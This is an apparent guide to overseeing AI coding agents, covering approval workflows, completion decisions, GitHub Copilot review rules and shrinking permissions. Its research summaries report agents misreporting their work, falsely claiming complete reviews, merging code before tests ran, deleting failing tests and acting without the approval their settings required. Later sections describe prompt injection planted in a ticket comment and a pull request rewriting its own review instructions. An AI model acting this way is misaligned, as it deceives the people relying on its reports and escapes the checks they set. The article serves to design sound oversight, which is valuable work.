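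Eleven of the 21 proposals express their policies in a formal language, but none includes a proof that its enforcement code follows the policy. Sankar and colleagues proved this in Lean for their guard, but it enforces a company's policy, whereas this review looked at permissions set by individual users. Twelve proposals are designed to require little effort from users. None of the 21 fully combines low effort, formal policies and deterministic enforcement.

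Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Four of them relied at least partly on frequent approval prompts. The usual alternative was a language model that reviewed actions, often giving the user little control. For example, they saw Claude create an email draft without asking when its permission was set to "Needs approval". They found no way to prevent this except by blocking the tool.

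ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action its permissions covered, including opening Gmail. Its agent mode, which works through a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser, and it opened the same mailbox without approval.

The researchers could test these products only from the outside, and the details may already be out of date because the products change quickly. Still, a team probably shouldn't assume that a setting labeled "Needs approval" stops every call. For important decisions, the tracker or the agent's credential should enforce the rule as well.

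### Handing over a reserved decision

Once the tracker refuses to let the agent mark a ticket "done", the team needs a safe way to carry out the human's decision. The simplest is for the reviewer to change the status by hand. When software makes the change after an approval, UT Austin recommends a fixed sequence, which looks like this for the export ticket:

1. **Proposal.** The agent records the exact change without making it: move ticket 214 from "in review" to "done", on the basis of version A of the code and test run 88.
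2. **Approval.** A human reads the proposal and approves it. The system stores the person's identity, the time, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the proposal and a random number that is valid only once.
3. **Recheck.** Just before it acts, the system confirms that the proposal still matches the fingerprint, the approval has not expired and nobody has used its number. It also confirms that the ticket is still in review and the code is still version A. If any check fails, it stops and prepares a new proposal.
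4. **Execution and receipt.** The system changes the status, reads the result back from the tracker and records it along with the approval.

The proposal has to be exact because a vague one leaves the important choices to the agent. If a human approves "fix the grades and notify everyone", the agent still has to pick the students, the scores and the recipients, and nobody has reviewed those choices. The lecture's example proposal, for a make-up quiz, names the student, the opening and closing times and a fingerprint of the questions. It also requires that the quiz still be unattempted and unpublished when the system acts.

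The fingerprint, a short code that software computes from the content, ties the approval to one version, as in Bindschaedler and colleagues' design. If a teacher approves grades for 120 students and one score then changes, the teacher has to approve the file again. This can be annoying when the change is a harmless correction, but the software can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones.

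The single-use number prevents the agent from reusing an old approval. A reviewer might approve the export ticket, notice a fault a minute later and move the ticket back to review. The code is still version A and the approval hasn't expired, so every other check would pass again, and without the number the agent could close the ticket a second time.

The agent must not hold the credential for the final step, or it could skip the approval. In one arrangement AWS describes, the workflow pauses and a separate approval application shows the request to the reviewer. That application holds the credentials and passes the reviewer's decision back to the workflow. In IT Brew's article, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends ordinary scripts for critical steps, because a script uses specified credentials and follows known steps. It can also save a description of the original state so someone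 can reverse the change.

The receipt should come from the tracker, not from the agent's own report. Lemkin's agent told him that a restore was impossible when it wasn't, and an agent could also report a change that never happened.

Some systems let a reviewer approve a type of operation once and then allow later operations of that type without review. AWS accepts this for routine work if each permission covers a specific command, set of values or resource, and if someone can revoke it. But a standing approval defeats the purpose of reserving a decision for humans. If a reviewer gave the agent standing approval to mark any ticket "done", the agent would be making the decision that the team wanted to keep.

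The sequence ensures that the system carries out only what the human approved, but the human may still approve a proposal without reading it carefully. A later section discusses this problem.

### When nobody answers

The sequence needs two time limits. One sets how long an approval stays valid. In UT Austin's example, an approval lasts 15 minutes, so the system can't act on one that is a week old.

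A request for approval also needs a time limit. AWS lists omitting one as a common mistake, because the agent's run can then stall indefinitely. When the time runs out, the system can notify a second reviewer, alert a manager or fall back to a safe default, which is typically to block the operation. UT Austin never treats the responsible person's unavailability as permission. The blocked request should return the reason, the current state and a new proposal, so that whoever picks it up can decide quickly. An emergency override is possible, but it needs stronger identity checks, more logging and a review afterwards.

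For the export ticket, blocking does little harm because the ticket stays in review. Blocking can be harmful if the agent is halfway through an operation. For example, if an agent has taken a website offline for an update and needs approval to bring it back, the website stays down until someone approves. The team can avoid this by having the agent request approval for the whole operation, including the restart, before it takes the website offline.

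## Who decides that a task is complete

The export ticket's agent may raise its own progress figure, but only a human may mark the ticket "done". Completion needs the stricter rule because a mistake there does more damage. If the agent reports 60 percent when the accurate figure is 40, work continues and someone will probably notice the gap. If the agent marks the ticket "done" too early, the harness stops giving it to an agent and people stop looking at it.

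Marking a ticket complete also triggers actions that were waiting on it, and reopening the ticket doesn't undo them. For example, an automation may close the parent ticket, another team may start building on the export, and customer support may tell the customer to try the button again.

The agent's judgment of its own work also matters most in deciding whether a task is complete. A progress report mostly describes what the agent has done, and the agent's tool calls can confirm much of that. A claim that the task is complete means that nothing is left to do, and an agent that overlooked a requirement while working may well overlook it again when it checks. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, from March 2026, Anthropic reported that agents tend to praise their own work confidently, even when a human would find it obviously mediocre.

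### A list on which every feature starts as failing

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes agents that stopped too early while building whole web applications. Such a project takes more than one session because a model can take in only a limited amount of text, and each new session starts with no memory of the earlier ones. Some agents tried to build everything at once and reached this limit halfway through a feature. In other projects, an agent in a later session saw the earlier progress and declared the job done.

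Anthropic's remedy was to define "done" at the start. In the first session, an "initializer agent" expands the user's request into a list of features. For a copy of the claude.ai chat website, the list had over 200 features. Each has a description, steps for testing it, and a "passes" field that starts as false. For the "New Chat" button, the steps are to open the main page, click the button, and check that a new conversation begins, shows the welcome screen and appears in the sidebar.

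A "coding agent" then works through the list over many sessions. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic employees, give the procedure for each session:

1. The agent reads the progress notes, starts the application and runs a quick test.
2. It picks exactly one feature that does not yet pass.
3. It builds the feature and tries it out in a browser.
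4. If the feature works, the agent saves the code and sets "passes" to true.
5. If any features still fail, another session begins.

A session that finds 140 of 200 features passing has 60 left to build, however finished the application looks.

The coding agent may edit only the "passes" field, according to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a set of notes on Anthropic's post. JR Academy, a training provider, describes a stricter version, in which the agent may change the field only to true and may not remove or edit test items. In either version, the agent decides when each feature is complete. Once it has approved the last one, the project is complete without any human decision, so this design would fail the reachability test described earlier. However, the agent may not redefine the target, for example by deleting a difficult feature or making its test easier.

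The target also comes from a model. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* points out that the initializer and the coding agent are the same system with different initial prompts. A team that wants to set its own target therefore has to read the feature list before coding starts. This is worth the time because any mistakes in the list become fixed along with it. Prabaker and Wilson acknowledge that the early lists, with hundreds of features, could force later sessions to carry out bad design decisions.

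### What was an instruction and what was enforced

Anthropic gave the model most of these rules as instructions, including the order of work, the browser test and the limit on editing the list. It chose the JSON data format for the list because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text. But as Prabaker and Wilson note, the format doesn't prevent destructive edits.

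*Claude autonomous coding*, a guide to Anthropic's example code, lists the limits that software enforces. Commands run in an isolated environment, file operations stay inside the project directory, and the harness blocks any command not on an approved list. These limits don't protect the feature list, because the agent has to edit that file. The approved commands include Node.js, so the agent could rewrite the whole file with a short script.

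A team could enforce the rule with a guard that compares the list before and after each change:

```
before any change to the feature list:
    if a feature, description or test step differs:         refuse
    if "passes" goes from false to true
       and no test run exists for the current code:         refuse
    otherwise:                                              allow
```

Unlike the rule JR Academy describes, this guard lets the agent set a feature back to false. A later change often breaks a feature that used to work, and the agent could not record that under JR Academy's stricter rule. If the agent wrongly sets a feature to false, it repeats some work, but wrongly setting it to true may end the work on a broken feature. Like the guard on the ticket, this one should run where the agent's scripts can't bypass it.

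Anthropic later published example code that enforces part of this. SourcePulse's *cwc-long-running-agents* describes a "default-FAIL contract", in which small scripts in the harness stop the agent from declaring success until it has produced observable evidence. The code was a demonstration for a 2026 event, and its description, reproduced in *Agent trajectory viewer*, calls it "example ingredients". A script that only checks for a screenshot might still accept one of the wrong page.

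### A generator and a separate evaluator

In the design Anthropic published in March 2026, one agent does the work and another decides whether it is complete. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator builds the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. An evaluator then clicks through the running application as a user would and grades it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets the work back with a list of faults.

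Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator challenges the proposal until they agree. One sprint, for a game's level editor, had 27 criteria. The generator therefore helps set the criteria but doesn't decide whether it has met them, and no human takes part in either decision.

Anthropic tested the design by asking for a program for making retro video games. A single agent produced one that looked plausible, but the characters in its games did not respond to the keyboard. The full harness produced games that a person could play, although the engineer got stuck behind a wall too high to jump over. Prabaker and Wilson put this run at about six hours and $200, and Anthropic says it cost over 20 times as much as the single agent. This was only one example, and the harness also added a planner, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement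 came from the evaluator.

At first, the evaluator found real faults, decided they were minor, and approved the work. The engineer searched its logs for verdicts that differed from their own and rewrote the prompt, and the grades seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this. Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. But the evaluator's standards came from a human's repeated corrections, so another team can't assume that a newly added second model will be equally strict.

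In a later test, the harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. But the evaluator could not hear the music, which human listeners thought was poor.

### When a new model no longer has the weakness

According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could take in, so Anthropic had the harness clear the conversation and start a fresh session with a handoff note. Within one model generation, these resets had become "dead weight" because Claude Opus 4.5 no longer wrapped up early.

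The accounts differ on when models stopped rushing near their text limits. Anthropic's March article says that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behavior, while Prabaker and Wilson say in their talk that Opus 4.5 showed it and that it disappeared in Opus 4.6. None of these accounts gives a rate for any model. The November post says Opus 4.5 still fell short on long projects, and it lists declaring the job done too early among the failures. So a model can stop rushing near its text limit and still declare a half-built application finished.

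A rule written for one model's weakness should have an owner who tests whether it still helps. Anthropic first cut several components at once and couldn't tell which ones mattered, so it removed them one at a time and compared the results. With Opus 4.6, it dropped the sprints and had the evaluator check the work at the end of the build. It concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only for tasks the model can't do reliably alone.

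That test works well for resets, which take time and money in every run, and the effects of removing them show up quickly. It works less well for a reserved decision. Suppose a team lets the agent close 20 tickets without approval and finds no false completions. An agent that wrongly closes 14% of tickets would still produce that result about one time in 20, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. A few good weeks are therefore weak evidence that the team can stop requiring approval, especially if nobody examines the closed tickets closely.

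### How often agents falsely report completion

Newer models still make false completion claims. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, on five file-review tasks. In one, the agent audits a billing service's security. The files fit in each model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to explain what its review had covered.

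The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. They measured this from the record of tool calls, and another language model then judged what each agent had claimed about its coverage. They also planted defects in the files. The 1,140 runs ended as follows:

| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
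| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Agents misled the user in 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, either by claiming full coverage or by not mentioning the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews. In another experiment with six of the models, requiring the agent to delegate to other agents led to more complete reviews, but agents still misled the user in 83% to 100% of the incomplete ones.

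These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues say that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior. They designed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. The result still matters for a completion rule because agents that skipped files usually gave the user no sign of it.

A guard could catch some of these cases by comparing the list of required files with the tool record and blocking the move to "in review" while any file is unopened. This check wouldn't ensure a careful review, since in 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

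Reports from everyday work are also unreliable. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled real conversations between developers and coding agents and checked 435 work reports against the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). This figure includes smaller errors, such as a wrong file count, so it isn't the rate at which agents falsely report that a task is complete.

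The researchers separately analyzed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done". The tests and upload were real, but the agent had sent the code to the wrong place, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. The sample excludes errors that users didn't notice, so subtler errors may be more common than it suggests.

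Correcting a disputed report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. Half the cases took under six minutes, but the slowest tenth took more than 32. These times exclude the user's reading and thinking.

Yang and colleagues also built a checker around GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they only asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. So the instructions given to a second model make a large difference. However, the scoring relied on the researchers' own reading of the records, and a faithful report can still describe bad work.

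### Code that passes its tests but isn't acceptable

Automated tests don't rely on the agent's word, because they run the code. The harness can also enforce them. Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify* describes a "stop hook", a script that runs the tests when the agent tries to finish and sends it back to work if they fail. But an agent can pass the tests without completing the task.

METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI models, compared test results with maintainers' judgments on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that accepts a solution if it passes the associated tests. Four experienced maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 contributions written by AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that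 maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed.

Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also had them review contributions written by humans and adjusted for the results. The finding of roughly half includes this adjustment. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a summary of the study, reports that the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark's. Maintainers' reasons for rejecting code included poor quality, damage to unrelated code and failures in the main function. The last two would matter to any user, but a company with lower standards than these projects might accept some of the code rejected for poor quality.

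The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones may do better. METR also stresses that the agents had no chance to revise their code after feedback, as a human contributor would, so the result doesn't show that agents are unable to write acceptable code. Still, a team that let tests mark tickets "done" would have accepted a good deal of work that a maintainer would have sent back.

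In an earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), reviewers examined 15 pull requests from agents and found none ready to merge. They estimated that a human would need 42 minutes on average to fix one, or 26 minutes if it had already passed the human-written tests.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests for one specific change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works. If a task can't be marked "done" until such a test passes, the agent may keep rewriting good code to match the test.

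Tests are weaker evidence that a task is complete when the agent writes them itself. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a project with 154 tests, none of which covered the application's core function. The agent also found a way to merge code before the tests started, because the project's protection rules blocked a merge only if a test had failed. A completion rule should therefore require a recorded pass, not just the absence of a failure.

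An agent can also make a test suite pass by deleting the tests that fail. *that time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026) considers blocking changes to test files but rejects the idea as likely to do more harm than good. It instead describes adding a line to the agent's instructions saying that reducing test coverage was worse than a failing test, after which the problem never came back. This is one person's experience, and no code enforces the instruction. A one-way rule would be a middle course that lets the agent add tests but requires a human to delete or change one. Because it would also delay legitimate corrections to outdated tests, the rule suits the few tests that define completion better than the whole collection.

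### Choosing a decider

For the export ticket, the team could let any of four deciders mark the work complete:

| Decider | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Faults that it runs into while working | Requirements it overlooked and work it skipped | Almost nothing at first, then corrections by users |
| Automated tests | Failures in any behavior that a test covers, including later ones | Behavior without a test, and most problems of code quality | Time to write and maintain the tests |
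| A second model | False claims about the work, and visible faults in the running program | Faults it excuses or cannot perceive | Model fees, longer runs and repeated tuning |
| A human | A result that works but isn't what the customer needed | Faults in anything the person doesn't try | Attention, and delay while the ticket waits |

If the agent broke the export while changing something else, tests would be the best check, because they can run again after every change with little extra effort. They wouldn't help if the agent had written a test that only checks whether a file appears, since an empty file would pass. A second model could open the file and find it empty. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends giving the final check to a model with a fresh context, so that the assumptions behind the code don't influence the verdict. A human who knows the customer might notice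 that the file has all the right data but in a format the customer's accounting software can't read.

The team can combine these checks by letting the tests and the second model send a ticket back but not accept it. Adding another check then never makes a ticket easier to mark as done. The checks that take the least effort should run first, so that the human sees only the tickets that have passed them.

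How well two checks work together depends on how often they miss the same faults. Suppose tests let through 50% of faulty tickets and a second model lets through 13%. If their mistakes are independent, 6.5% of faulty tickets get past both. If the second model misses only faults that the tests also miss, 13% do. Some overlap is likely when the same model writes the code, writes the tests and evaluates the result, so a team should measure the combined rate on its own tickets.

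A human doesn't have to make every completion decision. In a project with 200 features, the agent could mark each one as passing once a test has run, and a person could decide only whether the whole application is finished. A mistake on one feature would be fairly easy to correct, because nothing outside the project is waiting for that feature. Making one decision instead of 200 would also reduce the person's risk of fatigue. But they would need to use the application before deciding, because a list of 200 passing features is largely the agent's own report.

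## Separating the author of code from its approver

A rule that only a human may mark the export ticket "done" doesn't specify which human. Suppose a developer hands the ticket to an agent, skims the fix and accepts it. The same person has chosen the task, written the instructions and judged the result, and probably wants to close the ticket. Separation of duties prevents this by requiring someone other than the person who makes a change to accept it.

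### From bookkeeping to code

Businesses used this rule to prevent fraud long before they had computers. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, built it into a model of computer security. They argued that military systems mainly controlled who could read information, whereas businesses cared more about who could alter it. In their example, a purchase involves placing the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and paying. Someone who can do all four can pay an invented company for goods that never arrive. If a different person does each step, the records of a fake purchase won't match unless those people conspire.

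In the Clark-Wilson model, people can change important data only through approved programs, and the system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data. Someone has to check that this list doesn't let one person carry out steps that different people should perform. A person who certifies a program may not run it.

The export ticket's transition table can't express this rule, because it lists only roles, and two developers both have the role "human". The guard has to compare identities:

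```
approve(change, caller):
    if caller is not human:                    refuse
    if caller wrote any part of the change:    refuse
    if caller asked an agent to write it:      refuse
    otherwise:  record the approval for this exact version
```

The third check exists because a developer who asks an agent for code has much the same reasons to accept it as an author would, even though the developer didn't write it.

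The reachability test also has to run once for each person on the team, using only the moves that this person, the agent and any automation can make. If the search still reaches the accepted state, that person can get their own work accepted without a colleague. The state has to include who requested the change, because the guard's result depends on it.

### GitHub's rules for its coding agent

GitHub is a website where teams store and review code. A developer usually works on a branch, a separate line of the code that doesn't affect the main version, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. Copilot cloud agent is GitHub's own coding agent, which can do the work and open the pull request itself. GitHub's documentation of the agent's risks lists these limits, among others:

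| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Only people with write access to the project can start the agent, and it never receives other people's comments | A stranger giving it work or planting instructions in a public comment |
| It can push (upload) code to only one branch | Unreviewed changes going straight into the main code |
| It cannot run `git push` or other Git commands directly | The agent using its own commands to get around the branch limit |
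| It cannot mark its pull request "Ready for review" | The agent declaring its own work finished |
| It cannot approve or merge a pull request | The agent accepting its own work |
| By default, automated workflows wait until a person with write access allows them | Unread code running with access to passwords and keys |
| The person who asked for the pull request cannot approve it | A human accepting work they in effect commissioned from themselves |

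The agent's pull request starts as a draft, and the agent can't move it any further. Only a human can approve or merge it. The one-way rules don't apply to the code itself, so the agent can remove in one change what it added in the last.

Workflows are jobs, such as running the tests, that GitHub can start whenever code changes. They need a separate rule because they run before anyone merges the code. An agent following instructions planted by an attacker could write a "test" that sends the project's secret keys to an outside address. It could also edit the workflow files, so GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells reviewers to watch especially for changes in the folder that holds them.

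Under the last rule in the table, when a developer asks Copilot to write code, GitHub doesn't count that developer's approval toward the required number. This keeps the number of people constant. Suppose a project requires one approval. If a developer writes the code, at least two people take part, because authors can't approve their own pull requests. If Copilot writes it, Copilot is the author. Without this rule, the developer who requested the code could approve it, and the number of people would drop from two to one without anyone changing a setting.

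GitHub applies the same reasoning to automations that start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event. It attributes the resulting pull request to the person who created the automation, and that person can't approve it.

As worded, GitHub's rule covers the person who asked for the pull request but misses at least one other case. A colleague might review the code and then have Copilot rewrite half of it through comments, which would mean they had commissioned work too. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* also describes a wider exception, which lets owners and administrators merge a pull request that nobody has approved. For them, the person-by-person search would immediately find a route to "merged".

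### How the rules loosened in 2026

In March, GitHub made workflow approval optional. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that the agent had been treated like an outside contributor to an open-source project, which protected secrets but slowed testing. Administrators can now let workflows run immediately, though by default they still wait for human approval. Skipping approval lets code run before anyone has read it, but doesn't change who accepts the code.

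In July, GitHub changed how its task tracker handles agents that label, assign and close tickets. According to *GitHub Governance für Agenten in Issues* (2026), an agent now rates its confidence in each supported action as high, medium or low. GitHub applies high-confidence changes automatically and holds the others as proposals for a human. This adds a check compared with applying every change automatically, but the agent that proposes a change also decides, through its rating, whether a human must approve it. That matters little when the agent adds a label, but it also lets a confident agent close a ticket by deciding on its own that the work is complete.

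The August change involved a separate product, Copilot code review, which reads pull requests and comments on them. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced that automatic reviews could cover pull requests written by bots, and that pull requests from Copilot cloud agent would get a full review instead of a limited one. GitHub also dropped a size limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines. Copilot's reviews were only advice at this point, so they gave the human approver more information without reducing the approver's authority.

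That changed on 1 September, when Copilot's approvals became able to count toward the number a project requires. Before then, Microsoft's *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com* had described Copilot's role as advisory and left final sign-off to humans. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* sets out the limits on the new feature, which is still in preview:

- It is off by default, and administrators control it for the whole enterprise, the organization and the individual project.
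- Project administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve, for example the documentation but not the payment code.
- If someone pushes new code after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval.

The last limit ties an approval to one version of the code, much as the fingerprint does in the earlier approval sequence. But the feature still changes the result of the person-by-person search, because when only one approval is required, a developer can write a change, get Copilot's approval and merge it without a second person taking part.

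On 11 September, Copilot also began resolving its own review comments. According to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026), it does this when it reviews the code again and finds that a later change has fixed the problem. Human reviewers often do the same, and automating it saves people from closing outdated comments by hand. It becomes a problem when Copilot also wrote the fix, which a developer can request with a button on the comment. Copilot has then found the problem, fixed it and judged the fix, and a person who looks only at the open comments would see nothing left to check.

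In August, however, GitHub (2026) let administrators require one more approval than usual for pull requests that Copilot creates through Microsoft Teams, so a project that normally requires two would require three.

### Whether Copilot can approve its own code

With both products switched on, Copilot might be able to write a change and also approve it. GitHub's overview of Copilot code review doesn't settle whether it can. It says Copilot's approval can satisfy the requirement just as a teammate's can, and it mentions no exception for code that Copilot wrote.

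GitHub's other rules don't settle whether Copilot can approve its own code either. Authors can't approve their own pull requests, but Copilot's reviewer has its own account name, "copilot-pull-request-reviewer", so the software may not treat it as the author. When an automation starts the agent, GitHub attributes the pull request to a human anyway. The documentation of the cloud agent's risks requires a human to review and merge the agent's draft pull requests, but GitHub wrote that before Copilot's approvals could count. *Review output from Copilot* requires "another reviewer" without specifying a human.

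A team can check whether GitHub counts Copilot's approval by having the cloud agent open a pull request in a test project and then requesting a review from Copilot. The team should repeat the test from time to time, because the feature is in preview and GitHub may change it.

Even with separate accounts, the author can influence the reviewer. Copilot reads the project's review instructions from the branch under review, which GitHub presents as a convenient way for developers to test new instructions before merging them. A pull request can therefore change the standards for its own review. An agent could add "treat missing tests as acceptable" to the instruction file and submit code without tests in the same pull request. In Clark and Wilson's terms, the person doing the work could also rewrite the approved program that checks it.

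Copilot also skips some types of file, including those that list the outside software a project depends on. A malicious addition to such a list could do serious damage. A team that turns on approvals should therefore exclude dependency files and review instructions from the paths Copilot may approve.

### The case for loosening

Agents produce code faster than people can read it. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) reports an ArmorCode survey of 200 senior security and technology leaders, in which 40% named the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge. ArmorCode sells security software, so it has an interest in the result, but the backlog is plausible. @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026) reports that by May 2026, Copilot had carried out more than 60 million reviews, and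 more than one in five code reviews on GitHub involved an agent.

If colleagues must approve every change, they have to divide their attention between spelling corrections in the documentation and changes to the login system. A tired colleague may then approve both without reading them. The limits on file paths make it possible to let Copilot approve documentation changes, which could leave people more time to review the login system.

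Copilot's reviews are also quick, and they do find faults. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) gives GitHub's own figures for three levels of review:

| Level | Issues caught | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 57% | about 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| Balanced | 61% | about 4 minutes | $1.18 |
| Max | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

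The tests of Lite and Balanced covered 1.4 million pull requests, while GitHub tested Max on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, so the comparison between Max and the other two is rough. Balanced had the highest share of comments that pointed to real issues, at 75%.

### The case against

None of these figures measures how often Copilot is right to approve a change. GitHub published no accuracy figures for approvals when it announced the feature, and its overview of Copilot code review includes none. The most useful figure would be the share of approved changes that a careful human would have sent back.

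A rough calculation shows why the share of issues caught isn't enough. Suppose 20 of every 100 pull requests contain one serious fault, and Copilot approves whenever it finds nothing wrong. At a catch rate of 61%, it misses about 8 of the 20. If it never raises a false alarm, it approves those 8 along with the 80 sound ones, so about 9% of the approved changes are faulty. That is less than half the original 20%, which might be acceptable for documentation but not for payment code. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the 20% is invented and Copilot may apply a different standard when it approves. A fair comparison would also need the rate at which human reviewers miss faults.

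Approval also covers more than the absence of bugs, as the maintainers' verdicts in METR's study showed. According to GitHub's guide to reviewing agents' work, which @IT summarizes, a coding agent lacks the history of past incidents and any operating constraints recorded outside the project. A reviewing agent could have the same gap, although teams can reduce it by connecting Copilot to their ticket and incident systems. The guide, from May, recommends automated review as a filter before human review, not as a replacement. GitHub's overview also advises users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review, though the same page describes how Copilot's approval can count in place of a teammate's. Some organizations keep the older rule. A team at the UK's Ministry of Justice, for example, requires all pull requests to go through its existing approval process whatever Copilot finds.

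Here too, both checks may miss the same faults, since similar models may write and review the code. GitHub's tests give some support for mixing models. On a benchmark of 219 proposed changes, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model setup at the same budget. The gain is modest, and the test didn't measure whether models are worse at reviewing their own code. Users also can't choose which model Copilot uses for reviews, so a team can't easily ensure that it differs from the model that wrote the code.

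The case for loosening is strongest where a mistake would be easy to reverse and a human would have added little. Elsewhere, a team can raise the number of required approvals by one, so that Copilot's approval comes on top of the human ones. If two approvals are required, Copilot can supply at most one, so at least one colleague still has to approve, provided no other software's approval counts. This doesn't shorten the queue for human review, but the colleague can start from code that Copilot has already checked.

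### The Linux kernel's sign-off

The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, reserves a different act for humans, that of certifying the right to submit code. Each contribution needs a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name and email address. By adding it, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's open-source license.

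*AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the Linux kernel's documentation, forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human who submits the code must review everything the AI generated, check that it complies with the license, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. An "Assisted-by" line records which AI tool helped.

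However well an agent performs, it can't give the kernel's certification, because that requires a person who can answer for it legally. The argument for human approval on GitHub, by contrast, would weaken if Copilot became better than people at finding faults.

The developer who asked an agent for the code normally adds the sign-off, so the sign-off doesn't separate the author from the approver. The kernel's maintainers provide that separation by deciding whether to accept the contribution. They add their own sign-offs as they pass it on, so the finished record lists the people who handled it.

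Enforcement is also weaker than on GitHub. The sign-off is ordinary text that Git can add automatically, so an agent working on a developer's computer could insert the developer's name. The rule therefore works as a written instruction to the agent, backed by the developer's responsibility for whatever appears under their name. Signing also doesn't tell the developer whether the model reproduced someone else's licensed code from its training data, and the developer may have no practical way to find out.

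## Permissions that only shrink during a task

A permission ratchet removes an agent's capabilities as a task goes on, and what the agent has read affects which ones it keeps. Rules about tickets and pull requests don't change the agent's capabilities. Under those rules alone, an agent that can send email when a task starts can still send it an hour later, whatever it has read in the meantime.

### The shrinking set

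If C(t) is the set of capabilities an agent holds after t steps, the rule is:

C(t+1) ⊆ C(t)

Each step can remove capabilities from the agent's current set, C(t), or leave it unchanged. The agent can therefore never do more than it could at the start (C(t) ⊆ C(0) for every t). Only a newly authorized task can start with a larger set.

A harness can ensure that permissions only shrink by keeping a list of removed capabilities and never deleting anything from it. The list is a grow-only set, like the record of corrections described earlier, so the order of removals doesn't affect which capabilities the agent has left.

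Suppose the export ticket's agent can read the code, run the tests, open attachments and post questions on an outside support forum. When it opens the attached customer records, the harness removes its access to the forum. The agent then reads a comment that an attacker planted on the ticket, telling it to post the records on the forum so that a vendor can find the fault. The model may well treat this as a sensible request and try to post the records, but the harness will refuse the call.

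The rule suits agents better than people. An employee who lost access to email after opening the payroll file could hardly do their job, but an agent's task often lasts only minutes, and the next task starts with a new set of permissions. Agents are also fast. Silverlock points out that an agent with a database connection and an outbound path can copy a table to an outside address before monitoring designed for human speed reacts. So the outbound path has to be closed before the agent can start copying.

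However, the rule doesn't determine which capabilities to remove or when, and even a set that never changes satisfies it. *AI permissions that only shrink*, the web page of a small open-source library, gives the example of an agent that reads salaries and posts the top earners in a public Slack channel. By default, the library removes the rights to delete and execute when an agent reads confidential data, but it removes the right to write only when the agent reads data in a higher class, "restricted". In the protected version of the example, the library blocks the post only because the agent has also read restricted medical records. If the agent had read only the salaries, which count as confidential, it could still have posted the salaries even though its permissions had shrunk.

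### How Cloudflare's design removes permissions

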